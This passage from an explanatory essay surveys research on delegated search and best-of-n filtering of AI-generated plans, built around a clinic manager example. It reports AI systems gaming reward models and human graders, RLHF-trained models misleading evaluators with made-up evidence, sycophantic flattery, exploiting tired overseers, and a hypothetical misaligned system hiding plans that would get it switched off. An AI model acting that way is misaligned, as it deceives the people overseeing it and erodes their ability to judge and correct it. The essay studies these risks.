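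The guarantee also assumes that the agent sees all its candidates before proposing one. *Delegated Online Search* (Braun, Hahn and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent that must propose or discard each option before seeing the next, as a headhunter or an investment adviser might. In the worst case, the agent's own payoffs vary so much that it keeps waiting for a bigger one and passes up options that are good for the chooser. Her share can then fall to the order of 1/n, where n is the number of options, and allowing the agent k proposals raises it only to the order of k/n. An assistant that keeps all 1,000 drafts avoids this problem, but one that watches for job openings may not.

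Above all, she must be able to tell what a proposed plan is worth. If she can only form a judgement J of the plan's worth, the bar and the guarantee apply to J, not to its true value V. A plan she judges to be worth 99 will pass even if V is terrible.

A commercial motive like the phone company's is only one source of bias. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) models an AI adviser whose user keeps the final decision but whose aims may differ from the user's. In its delegated-search example, the user describes what she wants, and the system looks for the feasible option that fits the description best after subtracting a penalty that its developer has attached to some outputs. A user who understands the penalty can sometimes offset it by exaggerating her request. But if she does not know which options are feasible, exaggerating can leave her with a worse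 result.

### Options that nobody generated

Kleinberg and Kleinberg compare the chooser's result with the best candidate the agent drew, which largely leaves out a worry from alignment theory. In *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think*, the researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) argued that an overseer who watches an AI system for thoughts of harming people may find none, because the harm could be a side effect of something else. He compared this to the Hawaii chaff flower, which died out because people were building nearby and gave little thought to keeping it alive. To raise an alarm, the overseer would have to predict the consequences of a very complicated plan.

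Wentworth was writing about thoughts, but the argument also applies to menus. If the assistant's search doesn't account for patients who speak little English, perhaps none of the 1,000 plans includes an interpreter. The manager could read every plan without noticing the omission, unless she thought of interpreters herself.

In the comments on the post, Buck suggested asking the system whether people would be happy with the outcome of its proposed action. Wentworth answered that this does not rule out effects people would never notice but would hate if they did, and that overseers do not know what else to ask. Buck also doubted the premise, arguing that people will be watching for an AI that tries to gain power, so one that succeeds has probably had to consider what they would notice.

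Rohin Shah, another commenter, similarly argued that a misaligned system that people can still switch off has to avoid easy plans that would expose it, such as asking for more resources. Even if its search never generates those plans, something during training must have taught it to avoid them, and the people overseeing the training might catch that, though Shah conceded that they might not be smart enough to notice. His reply suggests examining how a filter was trained as well as what it displays.

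The delegated-search guarantee still holds against Wentworth's argument when the search produced a good plan and the filter withheld it. A bar works in that case because the company gains nothing by withholding every plan that clears it. But the guarantee does not cover plans that the search never produced. If the best of the 1,000 plans is worth 20 and a plan with an interpreter would have been worth 90, the guarantee is met even if the manager receives a plan worth 10, half the value of the best one in the pool. With a bar of 80, she would at least refuse everything, but she could not tell whether the pool was poor or the company was hiding good plans.

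Wentworth's argument also applies strongly to plans that the chooser does see, if they have consequences she cannot see. In the comments on the post, William_S asked why anyone who could not get a system to say whether people would be happy with a plan should expect to get a working fusion generator from it. Ramana Kumar replied that it is easy to turn getting something done in the world into feedback, but hard to do the same with people's happiness with the outcome. A chooser can enforce a standard for power output because she can measure it, but a standard for hidden side effects is only as good as her ability to find them. William_S suggested rewarding a system for critiques that make people unhappy with a plan, but admitted that it might also learn to talk them out of good plans.

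The commenter leogao added that if the system foresees a harm and does not care, a reliable method of getting it to report what it knows would let people refuse the plan. But an honest report will not include a harm the system has not foreseen.

Missing options are least worrying when the chooser already has a complete list. Kleinberg and Kleinberg analyse a second model in which both sides know every possible option and its value, but only the agent can find out, at a cost, which ones are feasible. A suitable acceptance rule again secures the chooser half the net value of searching for themselves, or about 32% if the agent can check only a limited number of options. Their example is an industry with a set of standard ways to structure a merger. A regulator who knows them all can ask about any that the firms fail to propose. The clinic manager has no such list, because she went to the assistant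 for ideas she did not have.

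## What best-of-n filtering does to the options that survive

The phone company kept good plans off the menu because it profited from doing so. A filter can also mislead the manager even when nobody profits from it. Any imperfect score rates some plans too highly. When an assistant keeps the top few of 1,000 plans, it keeps both good plans and overrated ones, and the score gives no way to tell them apart.

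### The optimizer's curse

Suppose four plans would each cut waiting times by ten minutes, and the assistant's estimates are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of two minutes. The highest of the four estimates will be too high by 1.03 standard deviations on average, so the assistant will typically report a saving of about twelve minutes, although the clinic will get ten. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. It occurs even with unbiased estimates, because the highest one tends to have a large positive error.

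If the plans differ in value, a high score reflects both value and error. Write the score as

S = V + E

where true value V has a standard deviation of 1 and the error E is independent of it. For S to correlate 0.7 with V, the variance of E must be 1/0.7² − 1 = 1.04. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2.04 = 1.43, so the best of 1,000 averages 3.24 × 1.43 = 4.63. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of a score is real. If V and E are normal with mean zero,

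expected V = S × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E))

The fraction here is 1/2.04 = 0.49, so a plan that scores 4.63 is worth 2.27 on average, as calculated earlier. The remaining 2.36 of its score is error.

| Plans in the pool | Average score of the top plan | Average true value | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.47 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 2.53 | 1.24 | 1.29 |
| 1,000 | 4.63 | 2.27 | 2.36 |

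The clinic still benefits from a larger pool, but it gets only about half of what the scores predict, and the shortfall grows as the pool does.

The manager can correct her expectations by multiplying every score by 0.49. This doesn't change the ranking or the menu if all the scores are equally reliable, but if some are more reliable than others, they need different multipliers and the ranking can change. Suppose an untested plan scores 5 with an error variance of 4, and a familiar plan scores 3 with an error variance of 0.5. Under the formula, the untested plan is worth 5 × 1/5 = 1 and the familiar one 3 × 1/1.5 = 2. A filter that ranks by raw score still puts the untested plan first, so it tends to fill the menu with the plans whose scores are least reliable.

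Even when all the scores are equally reliable, the order within the menu is a weak guide to which plans are better. With the correlation of 0.7, the first of the four plans is truly better than the fourth only about 64% of the time.

### Regressional and extremal Goodhart effects

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking what it was meant to measure once people optimize it. The optimizer's curse is the mildest form of this, which alignment researchers call regressional Goodhart. In the normal model above, a higher score always means a higher expected value, so enlarging the pool never makes the top plan worse on average.

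Extremal Goodhart, in which a score that is accurate on its training data fails outside the range of that data, is more dangerous. Suppose developers trained the score on plans with appointments of twelve to twenty minutes, and within that range shorter appointments cut waiting times without harming anyone. A plan for three-minute appointments may then get the highest score, even though doctors would miss diagnoses and patients would have to come back. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns from its training data to score longer answers higher, and keeps doing so past the point where length helps.

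The size of the pool matters here in a way it doesn't for random error. Ten drafts may not include anything as odd as a three-minute appointment, but a thousand probably will, and the filter will rank it first.

Both terms come from a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, which has two more categories. In causal Goodhart, the score relies on a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. In adversarial Goodhart, a system manipulates its own score. Gao and colleagues thought the models they used in 2022 were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not apply to models that could.

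### How filtering reverses a correlation

Filtering can also turn a harmless feature into a warning sign, an effect statisticians call Berkson's paradox. For example, a manager might have 400 plans, with 100 in each combination of cheap or expensive and easy or hard for staff to keep up. She can see each plan's price but not whether it will be easy to keep up. In the full pool, price doesn't help her predict this, because half the cheap plans and half the expensive ones are easy to keep up. If the filter removes the 100 plans that are expensive and hard to keep up, all 100 remaining expensive plans are easy to keep up, but only half of the 200 cheap ones are.

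A strict filter makes the effect strong. Let A be a plan's visible quality and B its hidden quality, independent of each other and each with a standard deviation of 1, and let the score be S = A + B. With D = (A − B)/2,

A = S/2 + D and B = S/2 − D

D is independent of S and has a variance of 0.5. In the whole pool S/2 also has a variance of 0.5, and the two terms cancel to give a correlation of zero between A and B. Among the top four of 1,000, the filter has removed nearly all the variation in S, so the variance of S/2 is only about 0.043, while D varies as much as before. The correlation within the menu is therefore

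(0.043 − 0.5) / (0.043 + 0.5) = −0.84

The four plans are still good in both respects, averaging about 2.1 on each, but the one that looks best is probably the weakest in the respect the manager cannot see.

If A and B matter equally, this does her little harm, because the four plans have nearly the same total. If hidden quality matters twice as much as visible quality, so that V = A + 2B, picking the best-looking plan on the menu leaves her about 0.52 worse off than picking one of the four at random. If the four plans were random, picking the best-looking one would leave her 1.03 better off.

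The reversal depends on the score responding to hidden quality. If the score ignores B, A and B remain unrelated on the menu. If the score also contains an error that varies as much as A or B does, the correlation weakens to about −0.44, because a plan that looks poor may have reached the menu through error rather than hidden merit.

Whether filtering makes a hidden flaw more or less common overall depends on how the flaw's frequency changes with score across the whole pool. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, prove that if a flaw becomes more common as scores rise, picking the top-scoring option makes it more frequent than in the pool, and increasingly so as the pool grows. If the flaw becomes less common as scores rise, the effect reverses. Someone who can test for the flaw can tell which case applies by checking how often it occurs at different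 scores in a random sample.

### A chooser who makes the same mistakes

Suppose the manager picks the plan she rates highest from the four top-scoring plans in a pool of 1,000, and that her judgement and the score each correlate 0.7 with true value across the pool. The value of her choice depends on how strongly her errors correlate with the score's errors.

| Correlation between her errors and the score's | Expected true value of her pick | Gain over taking the top-scored plan |
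|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.49 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 2.37 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 2.30 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 2.27 | 0 |

The person choosing is equally accurate in every row. But when her errors have a 0.8 correlation with the score's errors, her choice adds almost nothing, because the menu is made up of plans that the score overrated, and she tends to overrate the same plans.

Wahi describes a real system in which this could easily happen. A revised prompt led a model to adopt the vocabulary that an automated judge preferred. The share of its explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision in identifying defects stayed the same. A person who also takes the right vocabulary as a sign of sound reasoning would have approved the new explanations too. Filters trained on human approval are especially likely to share people's errors.

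### The overoptimization curve

Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as selection gets stronger. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores, which they called gold scores, as the truth. They used this gold model to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels. A language model then generated several answers to each prompt, best-of-n picked the one with the highest proxy score, and the gold model scored that answer.

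As n increased, the gold score first rose and then fell. The curve was

R = d(α − βd)

where R is the improvement in gold score over an unselected answer, d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the proxy. The slope is α − 2βd, so quality peaks at d = α/(2β), where the improvement is α²/(4β). At twice that distance the improvement has vanished.

With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, quality peaks at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats or about 150 draws. The improvement disappears at d = 4, or 16 nats, which would take about 24 million draws. Best-of-1,000 is past the peak but still keeps about 95% of the largest possible improvement. The decline is slow because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n.

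Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they tested it up to n = 60,000. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a fit to existing data alone. Larger proxies had higher peaks, and more training data generally helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The researchers attribute the fall after the peak mainly to extremal Goodhart, since normally distributed random error alone would have left the curve rising.

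Averages over many prompts hide how erratic single menus can be. One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Best-of-10 gave "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 gave a description of a tornado, which the proxy ranked higher but the gold model scored at −0.34. Best-of-30,000 gave an answer about potholes. The gold model scored it at 0.55, higher than the sponge, so its scores are evidently imperfect too. The experiment measures only how far a proxy departs from the model that labelled its training data, so it leaves out any gap between those labels and what people want.

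Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 draws to test how the height of the peak depends on training data. The height grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, so the exact formula remains uncertain, but growth proportional to M or √M fitted much worse. More training data lets a filter search a larger pool safely, but with steeply diminishing returns.

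### How many candidates are too many

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the rise and fall with two opposing terms. Suppose true values lie between 0 and 1, the score's root-mean-square error over random answers is ε, and C measures how rare good answers are. Up to a constant factor, the shortfall from good answers is at most

C log(1/ε)/n + ε√n

The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows because best-of-n can make any answer up to n times as likely as it is in a single draw. Mean squared error can therefore rise from ε² over random answers to nε² over selected ones, which allows an average error of up to ε√n. If ε is 0.01, this limit is 0.1 at 100 draws and reaches 1, the whole scale, at 10,000. Huang and colleagues prove that some cases come close to this limit.

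If the model produces every good answer reasonably often, best-of-n with a well-chosen n does about as well as any method could. In harder cases, even the best n leaves a shortfall that scales as ε^(2/3), while the best possible method's shortfall scales as ε. If ε is 0.001, those shortfalls are roughly 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

Huang and colleagues then had a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, answer school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test. They compared best-of-8,192 with a more cautious method that picks at random among answers scoring above a threshold, favouring higher scores.

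| Size of reward model | Change in accuracy, best-of-8,192 | Change in accuracy, cautious method |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Changes are relative to the model's ordinary answers. With the weakest reward model, selecting from a huge pool gave worse results than no selection at all. With the two strongest, even 8,192 draws did no visible harm, and there was no benefit from added caution. Two later papers also report a real but avoidable danger. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall on GSM8K, along with a cautious scoring rule whose results keep improving as n grows. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that well-tuned best-of-n is optimal when the goal is to beat a comparison answer as often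 as possible, though it can still exploit the score's errors if n is too large.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) distinguish four patterns as n grows: true reward may keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then recover, or keep falling. It can recover if the score overrates moderately good answers but ranks the very best correctly. If true reward keeps falling, it is best not to select at all.

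Their theorem that true reward changes direction at most once, for any bounded true reward, is too broad. Suppose plans in the bottom 90% by score are worth 0.5, the next 9% are worth 1, the next 0.99% are worth 0 and the top 0.01% are worth 1. The expected value of the top-scored plan is 0.54 for one draw, 0.73 for ten, about 0.1 for 1,000 and nearly 1 for 100,000, so it changes direction twice. The four patterns do cover every case in which average true value changes direction at most once as the score rises.

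In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues made a proxy agree perfectly with true reward except among the top 5% of 60,000 answers, where higher proxy scores meant lower true reward. From about 50 draws onwards, a tuned method that sometimes passed over the top-scoring answer earned 10% more true reward than best-of-n. A strict filter takes almost all of its menu from the 5% of answers that the proxy ranks wrongly.

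For questions with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, trace the pattern to a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If both kinds of score follow normal distributions, the averages decide the contest in small pools and the spreads decide it in large ones. Suppose right answers score higher on average, with means μ_c and μ_w for right and wrong answers, but wrong answers have the larger spread, σ_w against σ_c. Wrong answers catch up at roughly

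n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

If right answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones and have a spread of 1, n* is about 23 when wrong answers have a spread of 1.4 and about 270,000 when they have a spread of 1.2. A person looking at four answers could not detect that difference in spread, but it determines whether a pool of 1,000 helps or does serious harm.

### When errors have heavy tails

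In the normal model, enormous errors almost never occur. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are more common because their probability falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of options above a cutoff falls back to the pool's average as the cutoff goes to infinity.

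To see why, suppose the true value V is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², for x of at least 1. Among 1,000 plans, the four largest errors are typically around 32, 22, 18 and 16, while true values rarely exceed 3. The four plans with the largest errors therefore fill the menu, and their average true value is only about 0.1 above the pool's. A person who can recognise true value gains about as much from this menu as from four plans drawn at random. Nearly all of that gain comes from her choice, whereas in the normal model most of it came from the filter.

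Limiting KL divergence does not reliably prevent this. Kwa and colleagues show that when scores have a heavy tail, a system can reach an arbitrarily high average score by very occasionally producing an enormously overrated output, while its KL divergence from the original outputs stays close to zero.

Under other conditions, more selection keeps helping. Kwa and colleagues prove that expected true value rises without limit as the cutoff rises if true value has no upper limit and the error is independent of it and has a light enough tail. Even a large error can be harmless, as in Wahi's example of a score that overstates every option by the same amount. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so it picks the same option as a perfect score would. The same is true of any distortion that preserves the order, though it can still mislead a manager who reads the scores.

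Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings and 16,000 strings from a chat model, and searched separately for inputs with extreme scores. Most of the distributions looked close to normal, one was ambiguous, and the search found no very large scores. This suggests that errors in those two models are light-tailed, but the guarantee also requires errors to be independent of true value, which Kwa and colleagues think is unlikely in practice. In the contest between right and wrong answers, all scores are normally distributed and therefore light-tailed, but independence fails. Errors vary more among wrong answers than among right ones, so a wrong answer still ranks first if the pool is large enough.

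## When the filter learns what the chooser will approve

The manager's choice adds nothing when her errors match the score's, and training the assistant on her decisions can make them match. Each time she approves a plan, the assistant's supplier can add her decision to the score's training data, until the score predicts her judgement J rather than the plan's true value V.

### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

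The idea of a siren world comes from a 2014 thought experiment by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk. In it, a superintelligent AI wants to do harm, but its makers have confined it to designing future worlds and honestly describing how to bring each one about. If the people who inspect a world approve of it, it becomes real. The AI can therefore do harm only through its choice of which worlds to show.

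The people judge by what Armstrong calls inspection criteria. These include their values, how they follow up first impressions, the measures they rely on, and every trick they might think of to find out what is really going on. The criteria are still far simpler than a whole future world, so the AI can satisfy all of them and put as much misery as possible into the parts they don't cover. Armstrong described a siren world that he thought might fool him. It looks confusing at first, but the longer he studies it, the more he seems to learn about his own values, and he finds an answer to each doubt as it comes up.

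He then removed the AI from the scenario. If an AI could design such a world, that world is already one of the possible futures, and a program that ranked them all by the same criteria would find it without anyone intending harm.

A search for the best-looking world picks whichever ranks highest, however rare it is. This was Armstrong's answer to the objection that good worlds should be far more common than siren worlds, which need both the harm and elaborate machinery to hide it. He thought good worlds might well be far more common, but the top ranks go to what he called marketing worlds. These need not hide anything terrible, but everything in them serves to impress the inspector. For example, a world of puppets that constantly announce they are happy would score higher than a world of happy people, who don't spend the day saying so.

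A larger search is more likely to fill the menu with deceptive options. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one clinic plan in 100 is good and one in 100,000 is deceptive, meaning that it is bad but the manager would rate it above every honest plan. Good plans outnumber deceptive ones by a thousand to one, and a pool of 1,000 plans has only about a 1% chance of containing a deceptive one. A pool of a million contains about ten on average, and because the ranking puts them first, they fill all four places on the menu about 99% of the time. For this reason, Armstrong preferred limited searches, or accepting any option that is good enough.

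Problems are also easier to hide in a clinic plan than in a world. A one-page plan for a phone line can simply omit what happens to callers who hang up, while hiding the suffering of a whole population would take a vast apparatus.

The argument still applies when more checks are added, because the inspection criteria include all of them. The supplier might screen plans by their summaries, run an automated test for hidden costs, and have the manager read the plans that remain. A search for plans that pass all three checks will return plans that summarise well, pass the test and appeal to the manager. The checks still help, because having the quality a check looks for is sometimes the easiest way to pass it. But a pass is weaker evidence of that quality once the search has used the check to find the plan.

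### Building a system to please its judge

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that designers should not set up this contest. He was criticising designs in which one part of an AI system, the actor, proposes plans and another part, the grader, evaluates them. Suppose the system is meant to make diamonds, but the actor aims only for high grades. It will look for plans that the grader rates as likely to produce diamonds. A plan that exploits the grader's errors may score higher than one that works, so the designers must protect the grader from an actor they built themselves.

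Turner compared this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would evaluate as hard work. If he cares about her evaluation, he has a reason to look for ways to deceive her, whereas if he cares about the work, he may misjudge what it requires but does not look for mistakes. Turner was about 95% confident that people would not train a grader able to withstand an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% confident even if the grader was somewhat smarter than the actor.

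He objects to only some uses of grades. He accepts rewarding a system during training whenever it touches a diamond, because the reward shapes its behaviour but the system may come out of training wanting diamonds and not rewards. He also accepts a person thinking of a few plans and picking the one that seems best. He expected little trouble from a system that seeks approval for choices among a handful of simple actions, but serious trouble once an action could be as rich as three paragraphs of English, about the length of a clinic plan. Even if no part of it wants anything, a filter that ranks 1,000 such plans by predicted approval is a search for high grades.

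Critics replied that the alternative moves the problem into training. Someone has to train the system to want diamonds, and if she mistakes pictures of diamonds for real ones and rewards the plan that produced them, the system may end up pursuing pictures. The critics also denied that comparing only two or three plans is safe in itself, since safety then depends on what produced those plans.

Turner and his critics disagree about how exact each design has to be. Turner thinks a system with slightly wrong values can still produce good results, because it is not searching for the points where those values are wrong. He thinks a search for high grades is more fragile, because one badly overrated plan can ruin it. His critics think a powerful system pursuing the wrong thing will produce results just as bad, and that a grader need not be perfect if its errors are too hard for the system to exploit.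 Experiments could help show how easily a system finds such errors in human judgement.

### What happened when evaluators checked the answers

The best-known experiment is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a reward model on human judgements and then trains a language model to score highly with it. The researchers compared a model's answers on two tasks before and after this training. In one, from the QuALITY test, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, from the APPS test, it wrote short programs.

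Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each QuALITY answer and could see the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. They earned more for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model they were checking. The researchers used two reward models for QuALITY, one trained on human judgements of arguments about such passages and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. In a pilot study, people had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

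| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Error rate over all judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% to 58.5% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% to 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% to 45.7% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its made-up evidence, including statistics, was more convincing. Its faulty programs were more tangled and often passed every test the students wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, against 58.3% for the untrained model's, but the student ruled only the untrained model's program incorrect. The students spent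 slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so a lack of effort does not explain the errors they missed. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model's answers improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) question how ordinary this training was. They went through the code and found that the QuALITY reward models never had access to the passage, so they could not check the arguments they scored. The language model received only a small part of the passage during training, too little to answer 86–88% of the questions. Because it could not learn to answer correctly, it could raise its score only by making its arguments more convincing.

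Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full text, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while in the original experiment it stayed near 50%. When they cut the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly improved. It also did not fall as the reward rose, which it had done in their rerun of the original setup. The missing text therefore explains the lack of learning better than it explains the original result as a whole. They report that Wen's team defended the limited information as a realistic feature of human evaluation, though the original paper had not mentioned it.

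The critique tested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether people would have judged the repaired model's answers more accurately. It also does not overturn the original finding that people with the whole passage in front of them accepted more wrong answers from the trained model. The programming result looks more reliable than the QuALITY ones, since the cuts affected only about a third of the problems and the reward imitated what a busy checker looks at.

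Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in products that learned from users' reactions. In 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered people too much. Their rerun adds that training on approval can make answers more accurate if a score can tell right answers from wrong ones and the system can find the right ones. The clinic manager's approvals are therefore useful training data about staffing, which she understands, but poor data about patients who give up on the phone line, because she never hears from them.

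### When choices become training data

Approvals can train both the filter and the system that generates the pool. The image generator Midjourney shows four pictures for each request and lets the user pick one to enlarge. A public dataset, JourneyDB, collects the enlarged pictures, and developers can train new models on it. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyzed the long-run effect of such a loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*.

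In their model, the system draws K candidates and a person picks one. A candidate's chance of being picked is its appeal divided by the total appeal of all K. The next version of the system learns to reproduce the picks, and the cycle repeats. In one round, no kind of output can become more than K times as common. With a menu of four, the limit is a factor of four per round, corresponding to the 2 bits that one pick contributes, and a factor of about a million over ten rounds.

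Even a weak preference can greatly change what the assistant drafts. Suppose that 10% of its drafts sound confident, that confidence has nothing to do with quality, and that the manager is twice as likely to pick a confident plan as a plain one when she compares the two. If she picks from four plans at a time and each new version learns only from her picks, the confident share rises to 15% after one round, 57% after five and 95% after ten. By then, all four plans are usually confident, so her preference for confidence no longer affects which one she picks.

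Ferbach and colleagues proved that average appeal keeps rising. If w is a candidate's appeal and w* the highest appeal in the original pool, then

average w next round ≥ average w now + ((K − 1)/K) × variance of w / w*

As in the breeder's equation, the gain depends on how much the candidates differ, and selection reduces those differences until the average reaches w* and the variance falls to zero. The phrase "optimize human preferences" in the title therefore refers to what people pick. If the most appealing plan has a hidden fault, the loop converges on that fault too.

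They illustrated this with a small image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten classes such as planes and cats. A classifier stood in for the human chooser. When the classifier favoured planes, the generator was producing almost nothing else within ten rounds. When it favoured images it could classify confidently, whatever their class, some classes still became more common than others, because the classifier was more confident about some than others.

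Mixing in data that nobody has selected limits how far the loop drifts. With one third picks and two thirds real images, the ten classes stayed roughly equal while average appeal rose and then levelled off. In theory, keeping picks below 1/K of the training data, where K is the menu size, is sufficient to keep the system within a fixed KL divergence of the reference data, however many rounds it goes through. With menus of four and picks making up a sixth of the data, the limit is 0.92 nats, not much more than the 0.64 nats for a single best-of-4 selection.

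*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) extended the model to choosers who differ and sometimes choose inconsistently. Without reference data, the loop still converges, but a small change in people's preferences can lead it to a quite different endpoint. If the manager were 1% more likely to pick plain plans than confident ones, the confident plans would eventually vanish instead of taking over. When the share of reference data exceeds 1 − 1/K, which is three quarters for menus of four, the loop has a single endpoint, and small changes in preference move it only slightly.

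The reference data can be real examples or outputs of the original model, so this protection keeps a system close to its original state, including its faults. It may also fail if an adversary tampers with the picks. In an experiment on the same images, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not protect a model from such tampering.

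### Approvals from tired people

In these models, a chooser's preferences stay the same from round to round, but people who approve plans all day get tired. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that fatigue can feed back into training, so that "the human rater can become the exploitable part of the reward channel." An alert overseer examines a plan and may withhold approval, while a tired one approves it if the explanation reads smoothly. If developers treat both overseers' approvals as successes, training favours confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, even if nobody intends this. Those summaries and plans then make careful reading still less likely.

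Suppose that when the manager is alert, she approves 90% of good plans and 20% of bad ones, regardless of how they are written. When she is tired, she approves 95% of plans that are easy to skim and 70% of dense ones, regardless of quality. If she is tired for three reviews out of four, being good raises a plan's chance of approval by 17.5 percentage points, and being easy to skim raises it by 18.75. A system that learns from her approvals therefore gains slightly more from making plans easy to skim than from making them good.

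In their position paper, Mitchell and colleagues cite research on the separate steps of the loop, such as people paying less attention after many approval requests, but they have not measured the whole loop in a working system. They suggest looking for it by tracking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseer shows signs of fatigue. They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions while she tries to follow a plan with many steps. This explains why adapting may be harder, but it doesn't show whether people will adapt.

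### Sycophantic advice and the decisions people made

If approval training teaches systems to tell people what they want to hear, people's existing preferences might become more extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with about 1,500 American adults and 30 kinds of decision, including investing money, sharing it with a stranger and estimating a tax bill. Each participant faced ten of the decisions. They read about the problem, said which way they were leaning, and then either decided straight away or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and some had instructions to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

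The ordinary chatbot's advice favored the side the participant already leaned toward. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported that side, and about 62% of the considerations it raised did so. It also tended to agree with participants and flatter them. The researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, and every one gave more supporting than opposing considerations on average.

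The decisions moved the other way. Without a chatbot, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up about one standard deviation apart. Talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the gap to widen. Where a decision had a correct answer, talking to the chatbot also improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

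Extra flattery and agreement did cancel most of the benefit of advice, though. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the participant's leaning, and the narrowing shrank to 0.03 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be chance. Still, people did not end up further apart than they would have been without advice. Participants also found this chatbot slightly less useful, which is some evidence against the fear that users will keep demanding more flattery.

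Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learned something from the arguments and allowed for the slant they had come to expect from chatbots. People who used AI at least weekly moved more towards the middle than those who used it less, which fits this explanation, but the evidence for it is mostly correlational. They also caution that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identities are at stake. They cite an earlier experiment in which people who talked to a sycophantic AI about a personal conflict were less willing to repair it than people who talked to one that challenged them.

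The result is less reassuring for the clinic's menu, because the filter can drop a plan before the manager sees it. In these conversations, the chatbot slanted its arguments, but participants could still choose any option in the task, and more than a third of the considerations it raised went against them. A manager who knows that her assistant flatters her can discount its praise for the four plans in front of her, but she cannot correct in the same way for a plan it left out because she was unlikely to approve it.

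## How order, defaults and recommendations sway the choice

Even a filter that leaves out nothing important has to present its four plans in some way. One plan must come first, one may be ticked in advance, and one may be labelled "recommended". Researchers call these arrangements *choice architecture*, and they call a change in presentation that steers people without removing any option a *nudge*. The phone company got the choice it wanted by keeping plans off the menu, whereas a nudge leaves the clinic manager free to pick any of the four.

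### Defaults and order

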